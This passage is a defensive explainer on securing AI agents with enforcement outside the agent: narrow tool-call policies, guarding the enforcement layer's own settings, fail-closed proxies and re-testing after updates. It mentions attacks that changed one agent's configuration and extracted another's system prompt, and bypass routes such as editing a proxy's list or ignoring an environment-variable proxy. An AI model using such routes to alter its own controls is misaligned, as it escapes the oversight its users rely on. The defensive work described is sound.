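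Rules enforced outside the agent also restrict legitimate work, and people use agents for many kinds of task. But a single task often needs little access. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on one GitLab issue. The agent needs to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write to the page. Rules this specific are hard to derive from an ordinary request, especially after the agent has read untrusted text that could influence them.

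There is some evidence that agents can still be useful under narrow rules. The same paper reports that Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a policy, reduced the success rate of attacks in benchmark tests from 41.2% to 2.2% while the agent remained useful. These results come from agents with clearly defined tools, and the approach is harder to apply to an agent that operates a whole computer through its screen. The tests of NemoClaw and IronClaw didn't measure how much useful work the agents could still do.

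Preventing an agent from changing its own enforcement settings should disrupt its work less than restricting everything else it does, because few tasks require those changes. Installing an MCP server is a common exception. The agent could write the proposed change to a separate file, and the user could apply it from outside the session.

The outside layer's settings need protection too. An attacker who can edit the proxy's list doesn't need to defeat the proxy, and another control to protect the list would have settings of its own. This regress can end. In an ordinary computer, the hardware lets the operating system protect its memory from other programs, and the operating system uses that protection to keep those programs apart. Each layer depends on a lower one that the programs above it can't change.

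For agents, the chain of protections can end at the first layer that the attacker has no way to change. Where that is depends on the attacker:

- For someone who controls only text, it can be a policy file outside the agent's container.
- For a process running as the user, it has to be at least another operating-system account, or another machine if the user has administrator rights.
- For someone with a stolen administrator's token, it has to be a change that also needs a second person's approval.

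Moving a rule out of the agent helps most when the layer that enforces it is simpler than the agent. A person can read a proxy's list of ten addresses in a minute, whereas Claude Code has many settings that come from several sources. A separate service with thousands of rules may contain as many mistakes as the agent's own settings. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, small mistakes were enough to let attackers change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions for its model.

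The outer layer also has to fail closed. If the container's only network route goes through the proxy, the agent loses network access when the proxy stops. But if the proxy is set only through an environment variable, any program that ignores the variable can connect directly, whether or not the proxy is running.

A successful test covers only the versions and rules in place at the time. Christodorescu and colleagues call for a new assessment whenever the trusted computing base or its boundary changes. An organisation could automate part of this by loosening all the agent's settings on a test machine after each update, then checking that the outside rules still block the forbidden actions.
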